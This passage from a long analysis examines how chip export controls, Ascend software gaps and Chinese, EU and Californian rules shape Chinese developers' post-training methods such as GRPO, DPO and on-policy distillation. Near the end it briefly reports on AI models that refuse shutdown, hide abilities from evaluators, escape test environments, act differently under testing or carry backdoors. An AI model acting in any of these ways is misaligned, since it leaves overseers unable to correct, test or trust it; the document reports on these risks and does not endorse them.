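The published specifications and these prices imply ratios of about 3.4 for writing and 2.3 for training. The H20 did worse than this on both. For training, part of the reason is that replacing a few H800s takes many H20s, and large groups of chips are harder to use efficiently. Yan and colleagues found that five H20s could not match one H800.

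Their costs per token for a 14-billion-parameter model show what a developer could gain by using both chips. The units are best read as relative, and the totals assume that the model trains once on every token it generates.

| Chips | Writing | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 for both | 3.43 | 0.99 | 4.42 |
| H20 for both | 1.27 | 3.10 | 4.37 |
| H20 for writing, H800 for training | 1.27 | 0.99 | 2.26 |

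Splitting the work nearly halves the cost. In the first two rows, online RL costs about the same on H20s alone as on H800s alone, whereas training on existing answers costs about three times as much on H20s. This supports the earlier estimate that H20s weaken the case for offline methods.

The complete system achieved a smaller gain than one would expect from the table. For the same budget, it processed 1.31 to 1.50 times as much as clusters with one type of chip, and at the same speed it cut the cost by a factor of up to 1.46. The chips that write rollouts and the chips that train on them have to keep pace with each other, because rollouts that wait too long become outdated. The training chips also have to send new parameters to the writing chips.

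The saving depends heavily on prices, because most of the H20's advantage comes from its low price and its memory bandwidth is only about a fifth higher than the H800's. Li and colleagues put an H800 at $2.00 an hour. At that price, with the H20 still at $1.85, writing would cost almost the same on either chip and the split would save nothing. But prices vary between sellers and over time, so the H20 might also be cheaper where the H800 is.

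Alibaba, the Chinese internet company behind the Qwen models, has used this kind of split in practice. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes software from HKUST and Alibaba that sends each part of online RL to the hardware that suits it. In tests on separate clusters of H800s and H20s, it cut the time per training step by a factor of 1.31 compared with AReaL, a leading system for running the stages at the same time. Alibaba then used the software for a week on more than 3,000 chips to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product, Qoder.

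RollArt also found that H20s are not always better for rollouts. It compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On maths problems, where the model writes a lot in a few turns, the H20s took between 21% and 51% less time. On FrozenLake, a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took up to 47% less time. The model writes little in each turn of the game but has to process a growing history, and processing existing text depends on arithmetic speed. H20s should therefore suit training in ordinary refusals, but they may be a poor choice for safety training in which an agent takes many short actions.

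Li and colleagues, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the Chinese developer StepFun, spread the rollouts themselves over different types of chip. They combined H800s with two cheaper non-Nvidia chips, the BI-V150 and the A910X. At the hourly costs they give, all three offer similar arithmetic per dollar, but the BI-V150 has 2.2 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H800, and the A910X 1.7 times. The system moves long answers to the chips with the most bandwidth and keeps large batches of short ones on the cheaper chips. It generated answers up to 48% faster than the best alternative they tested.

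A company can also make rollouts cheaper by changing the model or how it schedules the work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a length of one million tokens, the larger of two new models needs 10% as much memory for intermediate results as DeepSeek-V3.2. Many of its parameters take up four bits each, so a chip has far fewer bytes to read per token. DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt rollouts when more urgent work needs the chips. The software saves each token as the model writes it, so an interrupted rollout can resume where it stopped. Starting again would bias the training towards short answers, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption.

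### Merging specialists by distillation

DeepSeek-V3.2's training ended with a long stage of GRPO that mixed reasoning, agent tasks and what the company calls human alignment. For DeepSeek-V4, the company replaced this mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation. It first trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. A single student then learned from all of them by minimising:

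```
loss  =  w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁)  +  w₂ · KL(π ‖ π₂)  +  …
```

Here π is the student, π₁ and π₂ are specialists, and each w weights a specialist by importance. The formula uses the same KL divergence as the drift penalty, but measures the distance to a teacher instead of to the starting model. It is called the reverse KL because it averages over the student's own answers, whereas ordinary distillation averages over the teacher's. The student therefore gets corrections for its own mistakes.

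Suppose only three words could come next. The student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The divergence at this point is:

```
0.5 · log(0.5/0.7)  +  0.3 · log(0.3/0.2)  +  0.2 · log(0.2/0.1)  ≈  0.09
```

Many developers save effort by looking only at the word the student chose. The estimate is then −0.34, 0.41 or 0.69, depending on the word. The estimates average 0.09 over many tries, but each one is very noisy. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this noise often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, of which there are more than 100,000. Storing all these probabilities for every teacher would take too much space, so the software stores each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

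DeepSeek still uses online RL but moved it to an earlier stage, where each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO with rewards suited to its area. The specialists need GRPO because distillation can only pass on skills that a teacher already has. A model learns to solve harder problems by trying different approaches and finding out which ones work, and distillation doesn't test whether an approach works.

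Distillation can still save compute in the final stage. If the teacher and student are the same size, each token requires about as many operations as in GRPO, because the teacher's forward pass replaces the frozen reference model's. But the student gets a correction at every token and does not need to compare a group of answers, so it can learn from fewer rollouts. DeepSeek's stated reason for the change, however, was to avoid the loss of performance that often occurs when developers mix many kinds of RL or average the parameters of several models.

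*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company ByteDance, found limits to on-policy distillation. The researchers distilled teachers into Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. On maths tests similar to the training problems, the students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores. On harder maths, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from. A stronger teacher prevented this drop only when the training data was also broader.

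The students also scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on tasks that combined two skills they had learned separately, such as writing code and handling long documents. Yet the study supports DeepSeek's decision in one respect. On the harder maths tests, students with several teachers scored 11.2 percentage points below the starting model on average, while models trained with mixed RL scored 15.7 points below it.

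Wang and colleagues did not test harmlessness. If it behaves like the skills they tested, a student could learn to refuse dangerous requests in conversation from one specialist and to write software from another, but still fail to refuse when working as a coding agent. Developers who use this technique would need to test refusals in agent tasks separately.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) describes two further ways the technique can fail. The teacher may give poor advice when the student's answer has already gone wrong in a way the teacher's never would. Training that scores only the word the student chose can make a bad word less likely without indicating what should replace it.

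### Rewards with few human labels

For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek trained two reward models on ranked answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The RL data included 12,000 questions about harmlessness, 66,000 about helpfulness, and about 80,000 on maths, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek therefore used less compute-intensive online RL mostly for goals other than harmlessness.

DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model instead of one that outputs only a number. The generative model reasons in writing about an answer and judges it against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. The same network writes and judges the answers, and RL improves it at both. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this approach needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

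A developer who uses the network itself as the judge saves human labour and no longer needs to keep a separate reward model in memory. But the network has to write out its judgements, which means generating more text than a single number. The change may therefore use more computation overall, so a shortage of chips is not an obvious reason for it.

Using the same network to write and judge answers also creates a risk for harmlessness training. If the network fails to recognise that an answer is dangerous, it may both write the answer and approve it. Human labels can reveal these errors, but a small set of labels will probably miss more of them than a large one.

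### How much of this the chip limits caused

Online RL clearly became cheaper in China, but companies with plenty of chips also want to spend less. Chinese teams mostly cite cost and performance as their reasons. *DeepSeek-R1* calls GRPO more practical for large models "with constrained resources", but almost any team has limited resources. Yan and colleagues say they want to "democratize" RL by making it cheaper. *DeepSeek-V3.2* acknowledges that the company used less training compute than its leading rivals, but it does so to explain gaps in the model's knowledge.

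Li and colleagues refer more directly to the supply of chips, listing "procurement constraints" as a reason why companies combine chips from different makers, along with cost and the gradual replacement of old equipment. Chinese companies may have good reasons not to say more, since a detailed account of how they cope with the controls would help the American officials who design them. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that the controls did not matter.

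GRPO's early history suggests that scarce compute was not the only reason DeepSeek developed it. The company first used it in early 2024 on a maths model with 7 billion parameters. A critic for a model that small would have needed about 112 gigabytes of memory, which fits on two chips. The memory saved by omitting the critic became important only when DeepSeek applied GRPO to models a hundred times larger.

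Teams with unrestricted hardware also adopted GRPO. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of how small models learn to reason, used it for about 5,000 chip-hours on a server with eight H100s. GRPO is therefore useful even without a hardware shortage, but a shortage may still have led DeepSeek to develop it earlier than it otherwise would have.

Zhang traces on-policy distillation partly to GKD, a method from Google DeepMind, and credits the American company Thinking Machines Lab with popularising one version. The technical reports Zhang cites as examples of its use come from four Chinese developers, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek. But leading American developers publish much less about their training, so they may use it just as much.

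The strongest evidence that the controls affected RL is the practice of splitting it between H20s and H800s. Nvidia made both chips to comply with American rules, so without those rules no company would have had to combine them. Other companies may split RL between old and new chips to save money, but the extreme difference between the H20 and the H800 comes from the thresholds that BIS chose. The rules also limit how long the split can last. Nvidia has needed a licence to sell H800s to China since October 2023, so a company that wants to train on them depends on old stock or rented chips.

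If Chinese companies obtain many H200s under the licensing policy of January 2026, they would have much less reason to generate text on one kind of chip and train on another, because an H200 is as fast as an H800 at arithmetic and has more memory bandwidth than an H20. If they then stopped splitting the work but continued to use GRPO and on-policy distillation, this would suggest that the controls had affected how they arrange their hardware more than which algorithms they choose.

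## The view that software is the tighter limit

On this view, software limits Huawei's Ascend chips more than hardware does, and this affects online RL most. By its specifications, the Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's arithmetic speed and nearly the same memory bandwidth, which should make it a reasonable chip for any of the techniques described so far. But to move a program from an Nvidia chip to an Ascend chip, a developer has to replace Nvidia's CUDA software with Huawei's CANN. Moving a program between Nvidia's H20 and H800 takes few changes because both run CUDA.

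SFT and DPO mainly need one program, the training engine, which updates the model. Online RL also needs a generation engine, a way to score the rollouts, and code that copies the new parameters to the generation engine after each update. The two engines must assign nearly the same probabilities to the same tokens, which no offline method requires. If software is the tighter limit, a developer with plenty of Ascend chips might still choose DPO, and having more of those chips would not change that choice.

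### Why two engines disagree

Developers use separate engines because generating text quickly takes different techniques from training quickly. Both engines load the same parameters, but computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. A language model performs billions of operations per token, and the two engines arrange them differently.

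A chatbot user would never notice the difference between the generation engine's probabilities and the training engine's, but it affects training with GRPO. Each GRPO update depends on the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when it was generated. Before the first update on a batch of rollouts, the model has not changed, so the ratio should be exactly 1. If the generation engine gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the training engine gives it 0.45, the ratio is 0.9, as if training had already made the token 10% less likely. The developer could bring the ratio back to 1 by calculating both probabilities with the training engine, but the rollouts would still have come from a slightly different model than the one used to calculate the ratio.

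Some disagreements between the generation and training engines are much larger than rounding errors. DeepSeek's recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the router picks, and training then adjusts an expert that wasn't used to generate the token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a fix that the company has used since March 2025, in which the generation engine records which experts it used and the training engine has to use the same ones. DeepSeek found this crucial for stable training.

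The way tokens are chosen causes another mismatch. Generation engines often exclude very unlikely tokens. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the engine excludes the last, it draws the other two with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The training engine still uses 0.6 and 0.3, so the ratio of training to generation probabilities is 0.9 even with perfect arithmetic. DeepSeek saves the list of excluded tokens, called the sampling mask, and applies it during training too.

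A further remedy discards some rollouts altogether. DeepSeek drops an answer from the update when both of these hold:

```
A < 0     and     average over the answer's tokens of  log( π_old / π )  >  δ
```

A is the answer's advantage, π_old is the probability from the generation engine, π is the current probability in the training engine, and δ is a threshold that the developer sets. If the generation engine's probabilities were typically 10% higher than the current ones, the average would be about 0.095, and a threshold of 0.05 would exclude the answer. The test detects differences between the engines as well as changes in the model since it wrote the answer. It applies only to bad answers because DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it.

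For its next model, DeepSeek tried to remove the rounding differences at their source. *DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels (small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip) whose results are identical to the last bit in training and generation, wherever a token sits in a batch. To do this, DeepSeek gave up some standard ways of dividing work across a chip and replaced Nvidia's matrix multiplication library. It then had to write new kernels to recover the lost speed.

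The mismatch is therefore a problem even with mature software, and solving it takes people who can rewrite basic operations. A developer moving to Ascend hardware would have to redo much of that work. DPO avoids the problem because one engine calculates all the probabilities in its loss, and small errors in the policy and the frozen reference partly cancel.

### What CANN lacks

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes an online RL method that teaches models to stop reasoning once they have an answer. Han, Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Nvidia A800s, then repeated the method on eight Ascend 910Bs, an older chip than the 910C. On Ascend they had to turn off torch.compile, a feature of the PyTorch framework that merges many small operations into fewer, faster ones, because the platform did not support it. They also kept each copy of the model on a single chip instead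 of splitting its layers across several, and changed the model's code so that the generation engine could manage its memory.

The training still worked. It made the model's answers to school maths problems 12% shorter and hardly changed its accuracy, which went from 94.77% to 94.69%. But the model had only 7 billion parameters, and this setup could not have trained a model too large to fit on a single chip.

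A year later the generation software still had serious gaps. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two models from the DeepSeek-V4 family on a server with 16 Ascend chips. One of them judged twenty AI models' answers to questions about values and safety. Yu had to patch the source code of vLLM-Ascend, Huawei's adaptation of the popular generation engine vLLM, in twelve places. The compiler behind torch.compile was still unavailable, and the alternative, which records a sequence of operations and replays it, came with a warning that it was experimental and could run out of memory or hang.

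Under sustained load the chips sometimes reported memory errors that crashed the program, so Yu added a monitor that checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The server's total output peaked at about four parallel streams of requests and fell sharply beyond that. At six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. This seriously hampers rollouts, which depend on large batches. Yu blames the operator library and the scheduler for this limit.

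The errors that caused no crash are the most worrying for online RL. When Yu split a model into two consecutive stages on different chips, the software merged several streams of internal data that should have stayed separate. The model kept producing text, but the text was corrupted. An engineer serving the model to customers might eventually notice the bad answers, but in online RL the training engine would train the model on them, and the engineer could easily blame the reward or the algorithm for the poor results.

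Yu eventually got both models to work correctly, but describes the measurements as rough. They come from one server and a demanding new type of model, with no matching test on Nvidia chips. A simpler model would probably have caused less trouble.

### Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend

Offline training needs new software too. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on models that process images and text, explains that standard Nvidia tools such as Megatron-LM and FlashAttention do not run directly on Ascend. One common image operation was so slow in CANN 8.0 that the team rewrote it as matrix multiplication. Huawei trained versions with 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, using SFT as the last training stage.

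*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is the most detailed account of such work. The team trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Ascend 910Cs to solve operations research problems such as scheduling and transport planning. They first trained it on a large body of text about the subject and then used SFT. Its average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The workflow did not include online RL, and it was meant to teach a specialist skill rather than safer behavior.

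With the open-source recipe available at the start, training used only 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. The team raised this to 34.22%, a 2.93-fold improvement on the same hardware. For the 910C, that is an increase from about 88 to 257 trillion useful operations per second. An H100 would deliver about 396 trillion at the 40% of its peak speed assumed in the earlier worked example. The 910C therefore went from roughly a fifth of the H100's useful speed to nearly two-thirds, although the comparison is loose because the 40% is an assumption and the models differ.

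The team found that, before these improvements, communication between chips took up 52% of the time the chips spent on individual operations. Ordinary matrix multiplication ran well, keeping the matrix units busy most of the time, but DeepSeek's new attention mechanism ran poorly. The part that calculates its parameter changes took 17% of the computing time, yet the arithmetic units it relied on were active for only about 9.5% of that time. Most of the remaining time went to moving data and working out which data to fetch. A single training step also launched 206,503 kernels, many of which only converted or copied numbers.

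CANN thus handles old, common operations well and new ones badly. This hurts any technique applied to a new model, including SFT and DPO. Online RL also needs a fast version of every new operation in both engines. *SLAI T-Rex* improved only training, so a team adding online RL would still have to speed up generation.

### The failed R2 run

The best-known evidence for this view is an account of DeepSeek's attempt to move to Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips after it released R1 that January. DeepSeek tried to train the successor, R2, on Ascend and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on the chips. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference (running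 the finished model). The problems delayed R2's release, which DeepSeek had planned for May.

The account shows that weak software, unstable chips or both could keep a very capable team from completing a training run in 2025, even with the manufacturer's help. It is less clear what this implies for the choice between online and offline methods, because "training" could mean pre-training as easily as RL, and a chip that can't complete a training run is no better for SFT than for GRPO. DeepSeek also reportedly found Ascend usable for generating text, a step that only online RL needs. But generating text for customers is less demanding than generating it for RL, because the probabilities don't have to match those of a training engine.

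### Online RL that did run on Ascend

A month before that report, Huawei researchers published a system for this purpose, *MindSpeed RL* (Feng, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They ran online RL on a cluster of 384 Ascend chips with models of up to 671 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1. They report 1.42 to 3.97 times the throughput of existing systems.

Much of the gain came from moving data more efficiently. In GRPO, the generation engine, the frozen reference and the training engine all need the answers and their probabilities, and other systems often pass everything through one central store. With about 1,000 questions per batch, 16 answers per question and up to 16,000 tokens per answer, this is about 15 gigabytes of data, which takes about 15 seconds to send at one gigabyte per second. With 8,000 questions, 64 answers and 64,000 tokens, it is about 3,100 gigabytes and takes about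 50 minutes. Feng and colleagues spread the store across the cluster's machines. They also moved the training engine's parameters to ordinary computer memory during text generation, which freed space on the chips for more answers.

Outside Huawei, Lu and Luo (2025, *Periodic Asynchrony*) ran GRPO on Ascend 910Bs at the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. They trained models on maths problems to compare MindSpeed RL with verl, a widely used open-source system, and with their own system, which starts training on each rollout as soon as the rollout is finished.

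| Model size and maximum length | System | Chips | Tokens trained per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16,000 tokens | MindSpeed RL | 16 | 62 |
| | verl | 16 | 156 |
| | The bank's system | 16 | 192 |
| 32 billion parameters, 16,000 tokens | MindSpeed RL | 64 | 6.6 |
| | verl | 64 | Ran out of memory |
| | The bank's system | 48 | 33 |
| 32 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | verl | 64 | 48 |
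| | The bank's system | 64 | 77 |

Changing the software made training up to five times as fast on the same type of chip. Part of verl's lead over MindSpeed RL may be because the bank tested a newer version of verl, from December 2025, than of MindSpeed RL, from September. In a separate test with school maths problems, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 80.1% to between 89% and 93%, depending on the system.

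Large differences between systems also occur on Nvidia chips. On eight Nvidia A100s, the bank's system was about three times as fast as verl. Poor RL software wastes chips from either company, so anyone comparing Ascend with Nvidia needs to know which software ran on each.

Huawei's 2025 report on Pangu Embedded, the 7-billion-parameter model that Han and colleagues used, also describes an online RL stage on Ascend clusters. The claim that the software rules out online RL on these chips was therefore false by mid-2025, at least for reasoning training.

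None of these experiments trained a model to be harmless, but their speeds suggest how long that would take. The GRPO run in the earlier worked example processed 800 million tokens. With the 7-billion-parameter model and short answers, Lu and Luo measured speeds from 167 tokens per second per chip with verl to 438 with their own system. At those rates, the run would take about 510 to 1,330 chip-hours, or 32 hours to three and a half days on 16 chips. The reward model would add to this time, and thousand-token answers might slow generation. The H100 estimate for a somewhat larger model was 157 chip-hours. Ascend is clearly slower, but a team that can borrow 16 chips for a week could still train refusals online.

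### The chips behind DeepSeek-V4

A large model whose RL was done entirely on Ascend would be strong evidence against the view, and some observers have wondered whether DeepSeek-V4 was one. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a method for overlapping communication with computation, which the company tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The method made general text generation 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, and uses such as RL rollouts up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek had therefore put real work into Ascend by the time it released the model. But it published only the CUDA version of this code, and it checked its other kernels against hand-written CUDA versions. This suggests that Nvidia chips were still its main development platform, but it does not settle which chips trained the model.

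News reports also point to Nvidia. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100 and which American rules barred from sale to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the scheme the report described. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. Both reports rest on unnamed sources, and the American government had an interest in showing that Chinese progress depends on American chips.

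The work by Yu and by the Shenzhen team shows that others can run and fine-tune DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend, but it isn't evidence of how DeepSeek trained them. Until better evidence appears, it would be a mistake to count DeepSeek-V4 as a success for RL on Chinese chips.

### Which parts of the gap are closing

The gap has narrowed most for SFT. A team outside Huawei reached 34% utilisation with a new 1.6-trillion-parameter model in 2026, and DPO should benefit almost as much because it uses the same training engine. Online RL also works on small and medium-sized models, but it is slower and takes more engineering time. It is least certain to work on very large models with new designs, especially for agents. Feng and colleagues measured how fast a 671-billion-parameter model could train this way, which is easier than completing a training run. On-policy distillation is similarly uncertain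 because the student model has to generate its own answers.

AI may speed up kernel writing, the slowest part of the work. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent that rewrites slow kernels, tests them and keeps the improvements. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) uses RL to train a 35-billion-parameter model to write Ascend kernels. The paper also reports that the usual tests tolerate numerical errors of around 1%, so they pass some incorrect kernels. Errors of that size may be harmless in a chatbot, but they could bring back the mismatch between engines that DeepSeek worked to remove. AI-written kernels could therefore help SFT sooner than online RL.

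Engineering skill matters at least as much as the chips. Yu concludes that patching, tuning and operating the software costs more than acquiring the hardware. A large company can spread that cost over many models, while a small one may find it cheaper to fine-tune offline or, where the November 2026 rule allows it, to rent Nvidia chips. If Yu is right, Chinese developers that lose access to rented Nvidia chips should cut back on online RL more sharply than those that can keep using CUDA on older chips, even when both have the same nominal computing power.

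## The view that rules and business models decide

A developer with enough chips and working software still has to choose how much alignment work to do, and what kind. On this view, laws and customers decide this. Chinese developers train their models to pass the government's tests and score well on public benchmarks, and would do much the same even with unlimited H100s. The Chinese rules are public and include numerical pass marks, so outsiders can work out which techniques the rules favor.

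### Registration in China

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the problem by methods such as retraining the model, and report it. Officials can issue warnings and order corrections, and in serious cases they can suspend a service. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt.

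In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) calls registration a "survival condition", because a company without it cannot legally serve the Chinese public. The application includes a self-assessment of more than 100 pages. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the process. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Another 955 products had gone through a simpler local procedure for applications that call a model someone else has already registered. Their makers can presumably leave most of the alignment work to the model's developer.

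### The tests

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out detailed tests in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with nearly the same tests, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but it is meant to support registration, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it.

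Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, seriously inaccurate answers and useless ones, matter in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

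| Test | Smallest question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The developer writes the questions and updates them at least once a month. Under the 2024 document, it can also run the assessment itself, as long as the responsible managers sign the report. The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses all political questions will fail.

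These tests take hardly any compute. A 10-billion-parameter model running on one H100 could answer all 3,000 questions, at 1,000 tokens each, in about 25 minutes at the speed assumed in the earlier worked example. Checking the answers takes longer because people have to read at least 1,600 of them, which is about 27 hours of work at a minute each.

The 90% mark is also fairly lenient. A model can give 100 risky answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, and a mild insult counts as much as a call for violence.

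### The cheapest way to pass

Developers do much of the work before training. They have to reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and then filter what remains. People check at least 4,000 items of the filtered data, and 96% of those must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that sample must be clean. Keyword lists and small classifiers can do most of the filtering with a tiny fraction of the compute used for pre-training.

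The national standard suggests fine-tuning the model on examples that annotators have labelled for safety. A human reviewer has to approve each example, so labour probably costs more than chips. The examples need to include both political questions the model has to refuse and ones it has to answer.

Filters around the model take even less compute, and providers have to screen what users type anyway. But developers can't use filters to pass the content test, because the 90% mark applies to what the State Administration for Market Regulation defines as original content directly output by the model, before any other processing. A developer therefore has to train the model to at least that level, and can then use filters to catch many of the remaining bad answers before users see them.

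Both documents mention reinforcement learning, alongside instruction fine-tuning, as a way to fix problems that appear after launch, but neither requires it. In the safety experiment by Xu, Fu and colleagues, PPO made more than 95% of answers safe, and so did DPO with repaired data. Their test differed from the Chinese one, but if the scores carried over, both models would pass the content test and DPO without all the repairs would fail. A developer that only wants to pass therefore has good reason to clean its preference data and little reason to use online RL, even if it has chips to spare. Offline refusal training could be common in China even without a chip shortage.

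The tests consist of questions and answers, so they do not measure what a model does as an agent with access to files and the internet. They also do not measure whether it could help an expert build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. In 2024 TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the requirements in the 2025 standard omit the passage. *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, also describes the final 2025 standards as concentrating on current harms rather than emerging risks from the most capable models.

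Developers must check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and monitor running services for attacks. Collecting questions that provoke risky answers is a basic form of red-teaming. But a company could meet all these requirements without interpretability research or automated searches for attacks.

It is unclear how strictly officials enforce any of this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports penalties against the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly, which is much easier for an inspector to detect from outside than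 poor safety training.

### Duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 put extra duties on developers of the most capable models because of the catastrophes such models might cause. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, is similar to California's law.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million |
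| Main risks | Illegal, discriminatory or inaccurate content | Large-scale harms, such as help with weapons or loss of control | Mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage |
| Main duties | Filter data, pass the question tests, register | Evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report critical incidents |
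| Work rewarded | Data filtering, SFT, input and output filters | Red-teaming, tests of dangerous abilities, security | Risk assessment and documentation |

None of these laws regulates the choice between DPO and online RL. European law encourages red-teaming more directly, because it requires developers to carry out and document adversarial testing. California mostly requires companies to publish their plans and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million. Mills notes that the EU has postponed its deadlines for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but these apply to particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, not to the duties in the table.

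Companies seem to respond to such laws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. None of these companies was under chip export limits, so new rules explain the change better than chip restrictions do. However, the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits, and a fuller framework does not show that a company trains its models differently.

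The difference in rules also affects how much outsiders can learn. A Chinese company submits its assessment to the regulator and does not have to publish it. This may partly explain why researchers found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports this count and notes that companies may have tested privately.

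Because the EU and California use training compute to decide who has to comply, a developer with few chips could also be exempt from the rules. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold, though the European Commission can also apply the rules to smaller models. An efficient Chinese developer might therefore face lighter duties abroad than an American one with a model of similar ability. It would then do less testing because the law required less, partly as a result of its having fewer chips.

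### Frontier risks and voluntary commitments

Chinese officials have paid much more attention to frontier risks since 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators or break out of test environments to enter real computer systems. The risks it lists also include insufficient alignment during training, the difficulty of explaining a model's reasoning, and American export controls, which could cut off supplies of chips, software and services.

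The framework is guidance whose stated purpose is to build consensus about good practice. Developers do not have to pass a test based on it before launching a model, though that may change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and that a major state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports from November 2026, describes plans for broader standards and legislation, without a timetable.

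Company commitments are also voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed a set coordinated by an industry alliance, according to China Daily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from a second round. It also found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the pledges it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where developers promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Companies in other countries also complied unevenly.

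DeepSeek has since published its own policy. It sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. MiniMax went further with its 2.7-trillion-parameter model, M4. After finding that M4 could break some modern encryption schemes and attack the company's own systems, MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version and offered them only to a few Chinese research institutions. No published rule required this, so developers evidently do some safety work beyond what registration requires. Restricting access to a capability also takes far less compute than training a model to use it safely.

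### Open weights

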